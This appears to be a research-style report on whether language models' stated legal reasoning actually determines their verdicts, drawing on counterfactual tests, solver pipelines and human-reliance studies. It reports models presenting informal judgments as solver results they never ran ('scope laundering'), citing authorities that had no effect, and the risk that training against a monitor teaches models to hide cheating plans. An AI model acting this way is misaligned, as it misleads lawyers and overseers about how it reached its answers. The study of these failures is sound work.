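Qwen3-8B answered 76.7 per cent of the ContractNLI questions correctly. If its two answers are independent, both are right about 59 per cent of the time and both are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, so the expected rate is 64 per cent. The observed rate was 67 per cent. The table compares expected and observed rates, in per cent, for the cases whose correct answers differ.

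| Model | European, expected | European, observed | Supreme Court, expected | Supreme Court, observed | ContractNLI, expected | ContractNLI, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 48 | 72 | 33 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 52 | 61 | 37 | 61 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 53 | 87 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 21 | 61 | 47 | 61 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56 | 43 | 72 | 67 | 64 | 67 |

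On ContractNLI, the models changed their verdicts about as often as one would expect if they read each obligation and sometimes got it wrong, so ordinary mistakes can account for the entire shortfall.

In the court datasets, by contrast, all ten observed rates are below the expected ones, some by more than 30 points. These models tended to give the same answer under both authorities even when that answer could be right under only one of them, which supports Sadhu and colleagues' claim that the verdict often depends more on the facts than on the authority. However, the accuracy rates come from the original sample, and the second comparison may have contained harder cases. Some of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

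The answers treated as correct are also open to some doubt. The European data lists the articles the Court found the state had violated, so a case in which nobody complained under Article 3 counts as "no violation" of it, even if the facts might have supported a complaint. For contracts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that many legally sound readings of ContractNLI agreements depend on assumptions not stated in the text, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether such an agreement contains an obligation.

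### A case name that may be redundant

CaseHOLD gave the lowest rates, from 0.0 to 21.7 per cent. The dataset, introduced in *Assessing Self-Supervised Learning for Law and the CaseHOLD Dataset* (2021), has over 53,000 questions. Each gives a passage from a judgment that cites an earlier case, with the statement of that case's holding removed, and the model picks the missing holding from five options. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the cited case, to *Doe v. Roe*, and left the rest of the passage and all five options unchanged, so the low rates may not be the strongest evidence that models ignore what they cite.

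A good lawyer might well give the same answer if the cited case were replaced. If a passage discusses whether a tenant's email counted as written notice and then cites a case, she can probably work out which of five holdings fits without ever having heard of the case. An unchanged answer would then show only that she had read the passage. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) supports this reading, since the models in that study still did well on CaseHOLD with anonymised citations.

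Sadhu and colleagues accept that their test can't distinguish a redundant name from an ignored one. They base their claim about unfaithful reasoning mainly on the other three datasets.

Qwen3-8B's rate of zero is also uncertain. The software found a case name in 24 of the 30 passages, and the model gave usable answers to both versions of 18, with no changes. The published confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 0.0 because resampling 18 unchanged answers can only produce unchanged answers. But a model that changed its answer 15 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no change in 18 cases, so the true rate might not be close to zero.

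### An article with no legal standing

Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the authority. Sadhu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using a placeholder with no legal standing instead of Article 3. They intended this as a baseline for how often verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the law.

On the Supreme Court questions, the real replacement changed more verdicts than the placeholder for four of five models. But on the European questions, the placeholder changed more verdicts than Article 3 did for both Qwen3-14B (51.7 against 31.0 per cent) and Qwen3-8B (43.3 against 33.3 per cent). The researchers conclude that they have not resolved the problem.

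The placeholder is a poor baseline, though, because a changed verdict may be the right response to it. The state had violated Article 8 in half of the original cases, so a model that detected that it had no law to apply would switch from "violation" to "no violation" in about half of them. Qwen3-14B did roughly this. Gemma-3-12B changed only 10.0 per cent of its verdicts, which on this reading is more worrying, because it seems to have reached much the same conclusions with no real article to apply.

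### Commitment and repeated mentions

If a model settled on its verdict before naming any authority, the authority would look like something it added afterwards. Sadhu and colleagues found no European case in which this happened, but they warn that the result may be an artefact of the method. The models nearly always restated the article in their first sentence, and the researchers took their first reading at the end of that sentence, so in those cases the method couldn't have detected an earlier commitment. In the earlier experiments, researchers used probes to read answers before the first word of reasoning, but nobody has published such a reading for these legal cases.

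The researchers also checked whether the authority appeared again in the model's output at or after the commitment step. It did in 20.0 to 70.0 per cent of cases on the first European pair, but how often it reappeared had no clear link to whether the verdict depended on it. On the Supreme Court questions, Qwen3-14B repeated the subject area after committing in every case, yet it had the lowest rate of changed verdicts, 30.0 per cent. Legal-Δ-14B never repeated the subject area and changed 70.0 per cent of its verdicts.

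These results give a lawyer no reason to think that a case mattered more if the report keeps coming back to it. They also don't show that the later reasoning ignored the authority, because a model can use an article without repeating its name.

### Size and legal training

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, changed its verdict on 76.7 per cent of the Supreme Court questions, the highest rate in the study, but on only 40.0 per cent of the European ones. It also identified the Supreme Court subject areas with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Each opinion has one main subject, so a perfect model would change its verdict whenever either the first or the second subject was correct. The first was correct in half of the cases, so a perfect model's rate would be at least 50 per cent, and 76.7 per cent may be close to ideal. The study included only one large model and tested it on two datasets, so it gives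 little support to the idea that size makes no difference.

Legal-Δ-14B was trained for legal reasoning, but apart from the 70.0 per cent, its rates were similar to those of the general models. Its developers published only the changes their training made to an existing model, not that exact model. Sadhu and colleagues applied the changes to the closest public version, so their results may not hold for the original Legal-Δ-14B.

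The researchers gave all seven models text to work from but no legal database, and cut the Supreme Court opinions off after 6,000 characters. They did not test a commercial research tool or a current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The results also do not show what models do without being told to name an authority. That instruction is realistic, since most legal research tools ask for citations. But those citations usually come from documents the tool has retrieved, and the full text of a judgment might influence a verdict more than an article number does.

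### Changing what the precedent holds

For the bakery's lawyer, the most useful test would keep the question about clause 14 the same and replace the judgment in *Hale* with one that holds the opposite. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, did something similar with an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant had supplied an army whose soldiers attacked civilians. The issue was whether, to be guilty of aiding crimes, a person must direct his help specifically towards them. Half the runs included a real precedent holding that he need not, which supported the conviction, and half included one holding that he must. The question in every run was whether to uphold the conviction.

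OpenAI's GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times and mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its rationales. It upheld the conviction in 49 of the 50 runs where the precedent supported the conviction, and in about three quarters of the runs with the opposing precedent. The drop of about 22 percentage points shows that the precedent influenced the verdict, but GPT-4o usually upheld the conviction with either one. Deciding against the precedent wasn't necessarily an error, since both precedents were persuasive rather than binding.

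In another version, Posner and Saran told the model to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. The choice of precedent then had no significant effect on the verdicts, although 89 per cent of the rationales still referred to precedent. A reader could not have noticed this from any single rationale. It is the clearest example in law of a model routinely citing an authority that made no measurable difference.

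GPT-4o also changed its rationales to fit instructions. For the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that supported the conviction, Posner and Saran told the model to follow each of five judicial philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time. Under legal realism, the view that judges do and should consider consequences as well as rules, it justified the verdict by citing the realities of modern warfare. The precedent may have led to all of these verdicts, but the explanations can't all accurately describe why the model reached them.

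Human judges' stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to how they decide. Of the 31 US federal judges who had decided the same appeal in an earlier experiment, 61 per cent mentioned precedent, but precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. The defendant's character did have a significant effect, yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy. The group was small, so an effect of precedent could have gone undetected.

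GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full documents were too long for it. The summaries could have left out some of the legal detail. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings, and precedent had an effect in the expected direction in all but one. In that one, GPT-4.1 tended to decide against the precedent it was given.

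### Newer models on a choice-of-law question

The best evidence that an authority can determine a model's verdict comes from a second experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026). The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages from a car accident. Kansas law capped some of the damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law did not. A court in Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, while one in South Dakota applies the law of the state most closely connected to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both parties lived.

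The accident always happened in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and both parties lived in the other state. A judge who follows the law must therefore reach opposite results in the two states on otherwise identical facts. The models received the full case file, including the briefs and the decisions cited in them.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the governing law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
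| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 got all 200 runs right, so moving the court from one state to the other reversed its verdict every time. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent because it followed South Dakota law in every run and Wyoming law in none. It applied the law of the parties' home state wherever the court sat, so the governing doctrine had no effect on its verdict.

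These results are a strong reason not to apply Sadhu and colleagues' rates to the newest models. They also show that a verdict can depend completely on the governing law, at least when the law points clearly to one answer and the file contains everything relevant. A research tool, however, has to find the law first, and the bakery's question may have no single right answer. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test requires the home-state result in every case, so perfect agreement might reflect some rigidity.

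The experiment changed the governing doctrine as a whole, but not the individual decisions cited in the rationales. In one South Dakota run, GPT-5 relied on *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter* and *Selle v. Pierce*, both real decisions in the file that applied the law of the parties' home state. Nobody reran the case without *Selle*, so it is unknown whether that decision influenced the verdict or whether GPT-5 would have reached the same verdict from *Chambers* alone.

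## Attempts to make stated legal reasoning determine the answer

Sadhu and colleagues told their models to reason step by step and name an authority. Many legal AI papers recommend similar instructions to make a model explainable. One common version, the syllogism prompt, tells the model to state a rule, state the facts that fall under it, and draw the conclusion. In the bakery example, the rule might be that an email counts as writing, the fact would be that the bakery gave notice by email, and the conclusion would be that it gave notice in writing.

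In *LexChain*, a study of Chinese tort cases, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) write that computational work on legal reasoning relies mostly on generic frameworks such as the syllogism. Barez and colleagues cite papers that use syllogism prompts and others that have the model break legal text into logical expressions first. These papers call the results more explainable because the results are more structured and closer to the legal documents. But a model that already favours one answer can fill in a syllogism as easily as one that works from the rule to the conclusion, so the format doesn't make the conclusion depend on the rule.

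To find out how common the assumption is, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints, up to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o classified the papers' claims from excerpts. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, for example to diagnose the model's errors. Another 15.2 per cent presented it as an explanation but did not rely on it for their method or safety argument.

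Of the 13 papers on law and finance, 3 made this assumption (23 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 50 per cent). This is too small a sample to show whether legal researchers make the assumption more or less often than others. The survey also counted only claims and did not test whether the reasoning in any of these systems was faithful.

### Rationales written from a known judgment

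Juris Policy Optimization trains models to predict criminal judgments in China. The model reads the facts of a case and must name the statutory article, the charge and the sentence. In *JPO*, the model first writes out four steps in a fixed order: the key facts, the articles that match them, the charge, and the sentence.

Court records contain the facts and the outcome but not these steps, so a larger "teacher" model wrote them for about 240,000 training cases. The teacher was given the judgment as well as the facts, and in early experiments it started from the known outcome and produced an explanation for it. A student model trained on such text may learn to justify answers instead of working them out. The developers therefore changed the teacher's prompt to require it to start with the facts, then move to the articles, the charge and finally the sentence.

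The new prompt controls the order of writing, but the teacher still receives the judgment and has to explain how to deduce it. If the judgment is a ten-month sentence, the teacher can pick out the facts that lead to ten months. *JPO* acknowledges that its teacher rationales may be post-hoc.

After the student has learned from these rationales, a second stage of training rewards its own attempts:

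$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The legal term measures how well the articles, charge and sentence match the real judgment. The structure term checks that all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency term falls if neighbouring steps don't fit together, for instance if the cited article doesn't govern the charge or the sentence is unusual for that charge. Software can compute all three from the finished text and the case data, but none of them tests whether the model used one step to reach the next.

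An example output in the appendix shows that structured reasoning can still rely on facts missing from the case. A man pushed his neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke a leg. The output cites the right article, starts from a sentence of about a year, and reduces it to ten months on the grounds that the man surrendered and confessed. The case facts printed above the output include no surrender or confession, and the recorded sentence was twelve months.

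### Editing one decisive fact

To test whether the model's output followed the facts, the developers' legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases. They changed details such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money, so that the outcome should change too. The developers then counted how often the model's article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. Unlike tests that swap the legal authority, this one changes the facts and keeps the law the same.

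| Version of the same 7-billion-parameter model | Rate of legally expected changes |
|---|---|
| Before legal training | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on forward rationales | 0.61 |
| Full method with forward rationales | 0.83 |
| Full method with answer-first rationales | 0.60 |

The new teacher prompt made a large difference. With answer-first rationales, the full method did no better than fine-tuning alone did with forward ones.

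The 0.83 is good evidence that the case facts drive the prediction, but *JPO* presents it as evidence that the written reasoning does, which is a different claim. Suppose a program looked up the sentence for each grade of injury in a table and then added four steps of standard text. Its output would change correctly after every edit to the injury, although the text had no effect on the sentence. To test the reasoning itself, the developers could edit the grade of injury in the model's written first step instead of in the case facts.

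The test also covers only factors that ought to matter. A model could respond correctly to all 500 edits and still give longer sentences to defendants from one region. If its reasoning never mentioned the region, that reasoning would be incomplete. The score depends on the direction of a change, so a reduction of one month would apparently count as a success even if the sentence should have fallen from three years to six months.

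These results may not carry over to other legal work. The training cases had one defendant each and usually one charge. On cases with several defendants, the trained model's score for predicting criminal sentences fell from 0.551 to 0.351. The bakery's dispute, which involves a lease, precedents and conflicting arguments, differs even more from the training cases.

### Checking the factors that a model credits

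A stricter test compares each factor's stated influence with its actual effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) study explanations that estimate how strongly a concept, such as a person's gender or experience, influenced a model. Researchers check these estimates against counterfactuals, which are versions of a text with the concept changed. People usually write the counterfactuals, which is expensive and measures the true effect imperfectly. Toker and colleagues therefore built LIBERTy, a framework for constructing datasets that pair texts with their counterfactuals.

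In an invented example of how the comparison could work for a legal report, the tool answers the bakery's question 20 times with the full file and finds the notice valid 16 times. Someone then removes one fact from the file and runs the tool another 20 times.

| Fact removed | What the reports say about it | "Valid" without it |
|---|---|---|
| The parties always sent notices by email | Decisive | 15 of 20 |
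| The landlord replied to the email | Nothing | 6 of 20 |

The reports cite a fact that hardly matters as a reason for the conclusion and omit a very important one. The model could still pass the test in *JPO* if its conclusion changed whenever the law required it to.

This comparison can also make an accurate report seem wrong. If the habit of emailing and the landlord's reply were each enough to produce the model's conclusion, removing only one would not change it, even though the report was right to credit both. The tester would also have to remove both together.

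### Handing the last step to a solver

In all these methods, the language model still produces the conclusion. Another approach has the model translate the law and facts into formal logic and leaves the conclusion to a solver, a program that applies fixed rules of inference. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to early AI research, including a 1986 paper that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. Lyu and colleagues (2023) applied it to chains of thought. In their system, as *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* (Han, Kou and colleagues, 2026) explains, a language model turns the question into a chain of executable steps, and a deterministic solver draws the final inference.

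The bakery's argument might look like this, where $e$ is the email:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Email}(x) \rightarrow \text{Writing}(x))$$

$$\forall x\,(\text{Writing}(x) \rightarrow \text{ValidNotice}(x))$$

$$\text{Email}(e)$$

The lines state that every email is writing, that all writing is valid notice, and that $e$ is an email. To check whether $e$ is valid notice, the solver adds the claim that it isn't and searches for a situation in which all four statements are true. None exists, so $e$ is valid notice. Without the first rule, such a situation would exist and the solver would no longer reach that conclusion. The answer therefore depends on the displayed rules, and the words "I act for the tenant" can't affect the solver because they aren't part of its input.

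The language model does see them, however, and it writes the rules. Because clause 22 of the lease requires delivery by hand, the second rule should be

$$\forall x\,(\text{Writing}(x) \land \text{ByHand}(x) \rightarrow \text{ValidNotice}(x)).$$

Nothing states that $e$ came by hand, so the solver would report that neither validity nor invalidity follows. If the model leaves out the condition, by mistake or because it is biased towards the tenant, the solver will prove that the notice was valid. Every step of the proof will be correct, but the proof will apply to a lease without that condition. *Law And Order* (2026), on translating tax law, similarly warns that a program that runs properly may encode a different rule from the legal text.

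### Results on real contracts

*Know Your Limits* tested this approach on confidentiality agreements. Five language models had to decide whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The researchers relabelled the examples by strict logic, which changed 89 of them from entailment or contradiction to neutral. For example, one passage let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This doesn't entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

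The table shows the percentage accuracy of three ways of answering, and the share of programs that still gave the solver no usable result after three rounds of repair.

| Model | Model answers directly | Model translates and decides | Model translates, solver decides | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
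| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

With three of the five models, the solver scored little or no better than the 48 per cent it would get by answering "neutral" every time. This is largely because unusable programs count as errors. When the program was usable, the solver was right 57 to 75 per cent of the time.

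When the model decided for itself, the researchers told it to answer by running the solver on its translation, but it didn't run anything. It often reported that the passage entailed or contradicted the statement when the solver, once the researchers ran it, returned neutral. The researchers call this "scope laundering" because an informal judgment looks like the result of a formal derivation. The rate was 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS and 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen when invalid programs are excluded.

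All five models were nevertheless more accurate when they produced the final answer themselves than when the solver did. A vendor choosing on accuracy alone would pick the version whose displayed logic didn't determine its answers.

Software can prevent scope laundering by running the solver and taking the verdict directly from it. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, a criminal-law system that works this way. It keeps a library of statutes in formal logic, matches the facts about each suspect to the elements of an offence, and has the solver determine which provisions apply. If the prosecution and defence agents supply conflicting facts, the solver identifies the conflict. The hard legal question may still come before the solver runs. In the bakery's case, someone or something has to decide whether a broken ventilation system is a "serious defect" and give the solver the answer.

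A solver also cannot recognise an invented premise. In one example from *Know Your Limits*, the contract passage required each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and duties that survive the end of the agreement. The researchers suggest showing lawyers the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one. The bakery's lawyer might read that the notice was valid if the landlord had waived delivery by hand, and could then look for evidence of a waiver.

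### When people write the rules

Solvers did better in US tax law, where people had already translated the statutes into Prolog, a programming language for logic. Kordjamshidi and colleagues used these rules and had language models translate only the facts of each case. On questions that asked for an exact amount of tax, GPT-4o was right 10 per cent of the time alone and 82 per cent with Prolog. GPT-5.1 improved only from 82 to 83 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, all 12 models did better without Prolog.

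The researchers then changed numbers in both the statutes and the cases so that a model couldn't rely on remembered answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on yes-or-no questions that involve numbers.

| Model | Alone, original | Alone, changed | With Prolog, original | With Prolog, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 84 |

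GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost about 25 points when working alone and none when using Prolog. Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute such drops partly to memorisation, and in a separate test Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original wording of a question from close paraphrases. Using a solver doesn't guarantee stability, since GPT-4.1's translations became less reliable when both the rules and the cases changed.

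The contrast with the contract results suggests that who codes the rules matters a great deal, though the two studies also used different tasks. People can code tax brackets and thresholds once and reuse them. A lawyer with a single lease is unlikely to pay someone to code it, and there is no agreed way to code terms such as "serious defect".

### Training against reasoning that comes too late

Other researchers have tried to change the chain of thought itself. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to do this by penalising inconsistent explanations during training. It only partly worked, because on complex problems the models often went back to plausible explanations that hadn't caused the answer.

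Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, take on a narrower problem, the reasoning that a model writes after it has already reached its answer. Their method, ProFIL, has four steps:

1. They force an answer after each step of a model's reasoning. The first step that yields the correct answer is the commitment point, and they call everything after it "theater".
2. They train a probe to recognise theater from the model's internal states, and then freeze the probe.
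3. During further training, the model writes eight chains of thought for each question. A frozen copy of the original model reads each one, and the probe scores the copy's internal states.
4. A chain with a correct answer earns its reward only if its average score is below a set threshold.

For a chain of $T$ steps with its commitment point at step $c$, the share of theater is

$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}.$$

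A ten-step chain that reaches the correct answer at step 4 therefore scores 6/9, or 67 per cent. This is a looser definition of commitment than the one used in the experiments on internal states, because the answer only has to be correct once and might change later.

The table compares ordinary training with ProFIL, in per cent. The theater figures come from the probe.

| Task | Theater, ordinary | Theater, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ProFIL |
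|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| Programming | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Use of software tools | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| General knowledge | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Parekh and Goyal summarise these results as reductions of 11 to 100 per cent, but the 100 per cent is a fall from three chains in 500 to none. The reduction in programming is much more substantial. A separate judge model, which didn't see the probe's scores, rated 49 per cent of the programming chains as faithful after ordinary training and 73 per cent after ProFIL. Penalising length alone made the chains shorter but raised theater to 37.4 per cent. The effect on programming accuracy is unclear, since ProFIL did better at its best point during training but worse at the end. Each result comes from a single training run.

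Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor detects, as OpenAI found when it penalised written plans to cheat. Parekh and Goyal checked for this on the programming tasks by forcing the model to answer again after training. The frozen probe still separated theater from other reasoning perfectly, so the model hadn't learned to evade it.

The ProFIL paper reports no experiments on a set of legal tasks and states that the method doesn't test whether the visible reasoning caused the answer. A model that chose "valid" because its user acted for the tenant could pass the filter by writing one sentence about the statute and stopping. ProFIL might remove a pretence of weighing *Dunmore* after the model had reached its answer, but the lawyer still needs an analysis of *Dunmore* in the report, whether or not it influenced the conclusion. A legal version would therefore have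 to filter only the chain of thought, not the report. It would also need training questions with known answers, such as whether a thirty-day period had expired, because forced answering can't identify the first correct answer to a question on which courts disagree.

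## What lawyers can and cannot check from a displayed rationale

If a lawyer needs an analysis of *Dunmore* whether or not the case affected the tool's conclusion, it is fair to ask why it matters whether it did. The bakery's lawyer has to decide whether the notice was valid, and a sound argument supports her answer regardless of how the model reached its conclusion.

### The case for judging only the argument

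Lawyers have long distinguished how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge defends it. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he would study a case, brood over it and wait for a hunch. The reasons came afterwards in the written opinion, which he called the "apologia" for the decision. But he still expected a judge to find reasons that would satisfy critics, who can assess those reasons without knowing about the hunch.

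People also often misreport their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

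A partner who reviews an associate's memo checks the cases and judges the argument, but she doesn't know what caused the associate to reach the conclusion. The Supreme Court discouraged that kind of inquiry in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), when it said that a cabinet secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached a decision, and compared him to a judge. It seems unreasonable to demand a causal account from software when judges and associates can't reliably give one.

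This defence is right about any argument the lawyer checks completely. If she has read the statute, the lease and both cases, searched for contrary decisions, and agrees that the notice was valid, it doesn't matter that the model favoured tenants, but by then she has repeated most of the research.

### Why causes matter to a reader who can't recheck everything

A legal argument can fail because of one decision it never mentions, so a lawyer has to judge what a memo omits as well as what it contains. How much she can infer from an omission depends on how the AI tool chose its authorities.

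Suppose that a serious contrary decision exists for 30 per cent of questions like the bakery's. When there is one, an even-handed tool reports it 90 per cent of the time, and a tool that leans towards its user's client reports it 40 per cent of the time. Neither ever invents one. If a memo from the even-handed tool mentions no contrary decision, the chance that one exists is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%.$$

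For the tool that leans, it is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7} \approx 20\%.$$

The second memo leaves the lawyer with five times the risk of the first, even if the two match word for word and every sentence in both is true.

The wording of a question can also change the answer without appearing in the reasoning, as cues did in the experiments with planted hints. If the lawyer's statement "I act for the tenant" produced the conclusion, the memo isn't an independent second opinion, and its agreement with her shouldn't make her more confident.

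A firm that handles many leases will also want the tool to treat similar matters alike. If the tool gave *Dunmore* less weight because the lease in that case required registered post, it should give the case more weight for a tenant whose lease has the same requirement. If the tool added that reason only after reaching its conclusion, the firm can't rely on the reason to predict the next answer.

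An AI tool may give different answers even on the same matter. Lee Peoples tested five AI tools on seven legal problems in spring 2024, according to a review in the online journal Jotwell. Peoples argued that inconsistent answers to identical prompts are a problem for a legal system built on precedent. Newer models can be much more consistent when the law is clear, as GPT-5 was in Posner and Saran's choice-of-law case.

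Courts sometimes examine whether an acceptable reason was the real one. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor who appears to have excluded jurors because of their race must give another reason, and the judge must decide whether to believe it. Inattention would be an acceptable reason, but the explanation looks false if the prosecutor kept white jurors who were equally inattentive. This is close to a counterfactual test, since the judge looks at what happened when the stated reason applied but the juror's race was different.

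The comparison with an associate also has limits. A partner can question an associate and learn over the years what kinds of mistakes that person makes. But a vendor may change a model without the lawyer noticing, and a bias in one model can affect every firm that uses it. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are a reason to be careful with people's explanations of themselves, but they don't make a model's explanations any more trustworthy.

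### Questions about one invented memo

Suppose the tool turns its research into this short memo:

> The bakery's email was notice in writing. Under section 7 of the Electronic Records Act, an electronic record has the same legal force as a paper record, and *Hale* applied this rule to a lease. *Dunmore* carries less weight because the lease in that case required registered post. Clause 22 of the bakery's lease requires delivery by hand, but the landlord waived this requirement by replying to the email. He received the email on 2 February, so his thirty days ended on 4 March.

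The table sorts the lawyer's questions by what she would need to answer them.

| What she needs | Question | How she would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The report and legal sources | Did the court in *Hale* apply section 7 to a lease? | Read the judgment. |
| The report and legal sources | Is *Hale* still good law? | Check a citator such as KeyCite and read any later decision it flags. |
| The report and legal sources | Did the thirty days end on 4 March? | Check the date of receipt and how the lease counts days. |
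| The report and legal sources | Did the landlord's reply waive clause 22? | Read the reply and the law on waiver. |
| The report and legal sources | Is there a contrary decision? | Search for one herself. |
| A second run with altered inputs | Did her client's side affect the conclusion? | Name the landlord as the client and change nothing else. |
| A second run with altered inputs | Did the conclusion depend on the landlord's reply? | Remove the reply from the file. |
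| A second run with altered inputs | Did the partner's opinion affect the conclusion? | Remove the partner's email from the file. |
| Access to the system | Did the tool find a contrary decision and leave it out? | Inspect the complete record of searches, documents and drafts. |
| Access to the system | Did the reasoning summary omit a doubt? | Compare it with the raw chain of thought. |
| Access to the system | Had the model settled on "valid" before it considered *Dunmore*? | Stop the reasoning early or probe the internal states. |

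A lawyer can use sources to check nearly everything that determines whether the advice is right, but some checks take much more effort than others. Checking a date takes a minute, but searching for a contrary decision means repeating part of the research. A complete record of the tool's own searches would make this easier.

A lawyer who tests for bias by rerunning a question with the other side named as the client needs to run each version several times to rule out chance. If the tool finds a notice valid 60 per cent of the time whichever side she names, one run for each side will produce different conclusions 48 per cent of the time. With five runs for each side, all ten conclusions would favour the named client by chance less than once in a thousand times. She only has to read the ten conclusions, so this may be practical for an important point.

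*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of mistake. The list includes checks on the cited cases and review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case and can catch a weak argument, such as a needless concession. All of these remedies use something outside the model's explanation.

### How people use explanations and sources

A lawyer could still use a displayed rationale as a guide to what to check. Most experiments on whether people do this recruited students or members of the public.

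Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, each time with a short rationale. Those with access consulted it on slightly over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

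The 79.8 per cent probably overstates how much people deferred to the assistant, because many would have chosen the obvious wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Counting puzzles on which they never consulted it, people with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right where it was accurate and 31.5 per cent right where it wasn't. They were also more confident, averaging 77 out of 100 against 65 for people working alone. But the assistant always gave a rationale, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of the answer.

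In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half the participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Those people rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0 per cent. Lawyers have strong reasons to be accurate, but they seldom get such quick feedback. The bakery's lawyer might learn of a mistake from a judge months later, or never. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) names law as a field where the risk is most acute, although Shaw and Nave didn't specifically test lawyers.

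*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that did vary the explanation. The researchers showed 308 American adults answers to eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half the answers shown were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows the percentage of cases in which participants agreed with the answer.

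| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation only | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources only | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The experiment used questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Sources alone helped participants reject wrong answers, while explanations made participants more likely to agree with any answer. When participants saw both, as lawyers do in a legal research report, they agreed with wrong answers about as often as when they saw neither.

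Participants opened a source in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases that had sources. Checking sources can help, though. In a smaller study reported in the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They overcame a wrong answer in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked its sources.

A study using logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had a more favourable result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 60 per cent of those answers were right. People who saw only the answer got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 55.5 per cent for those who also saw a human expert's explanation and 72.5 per cent for those who also saw ChatGPT's. But people who saw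 ChatGPT's explanation still corrected only 47.5 per cent of its mistakes.

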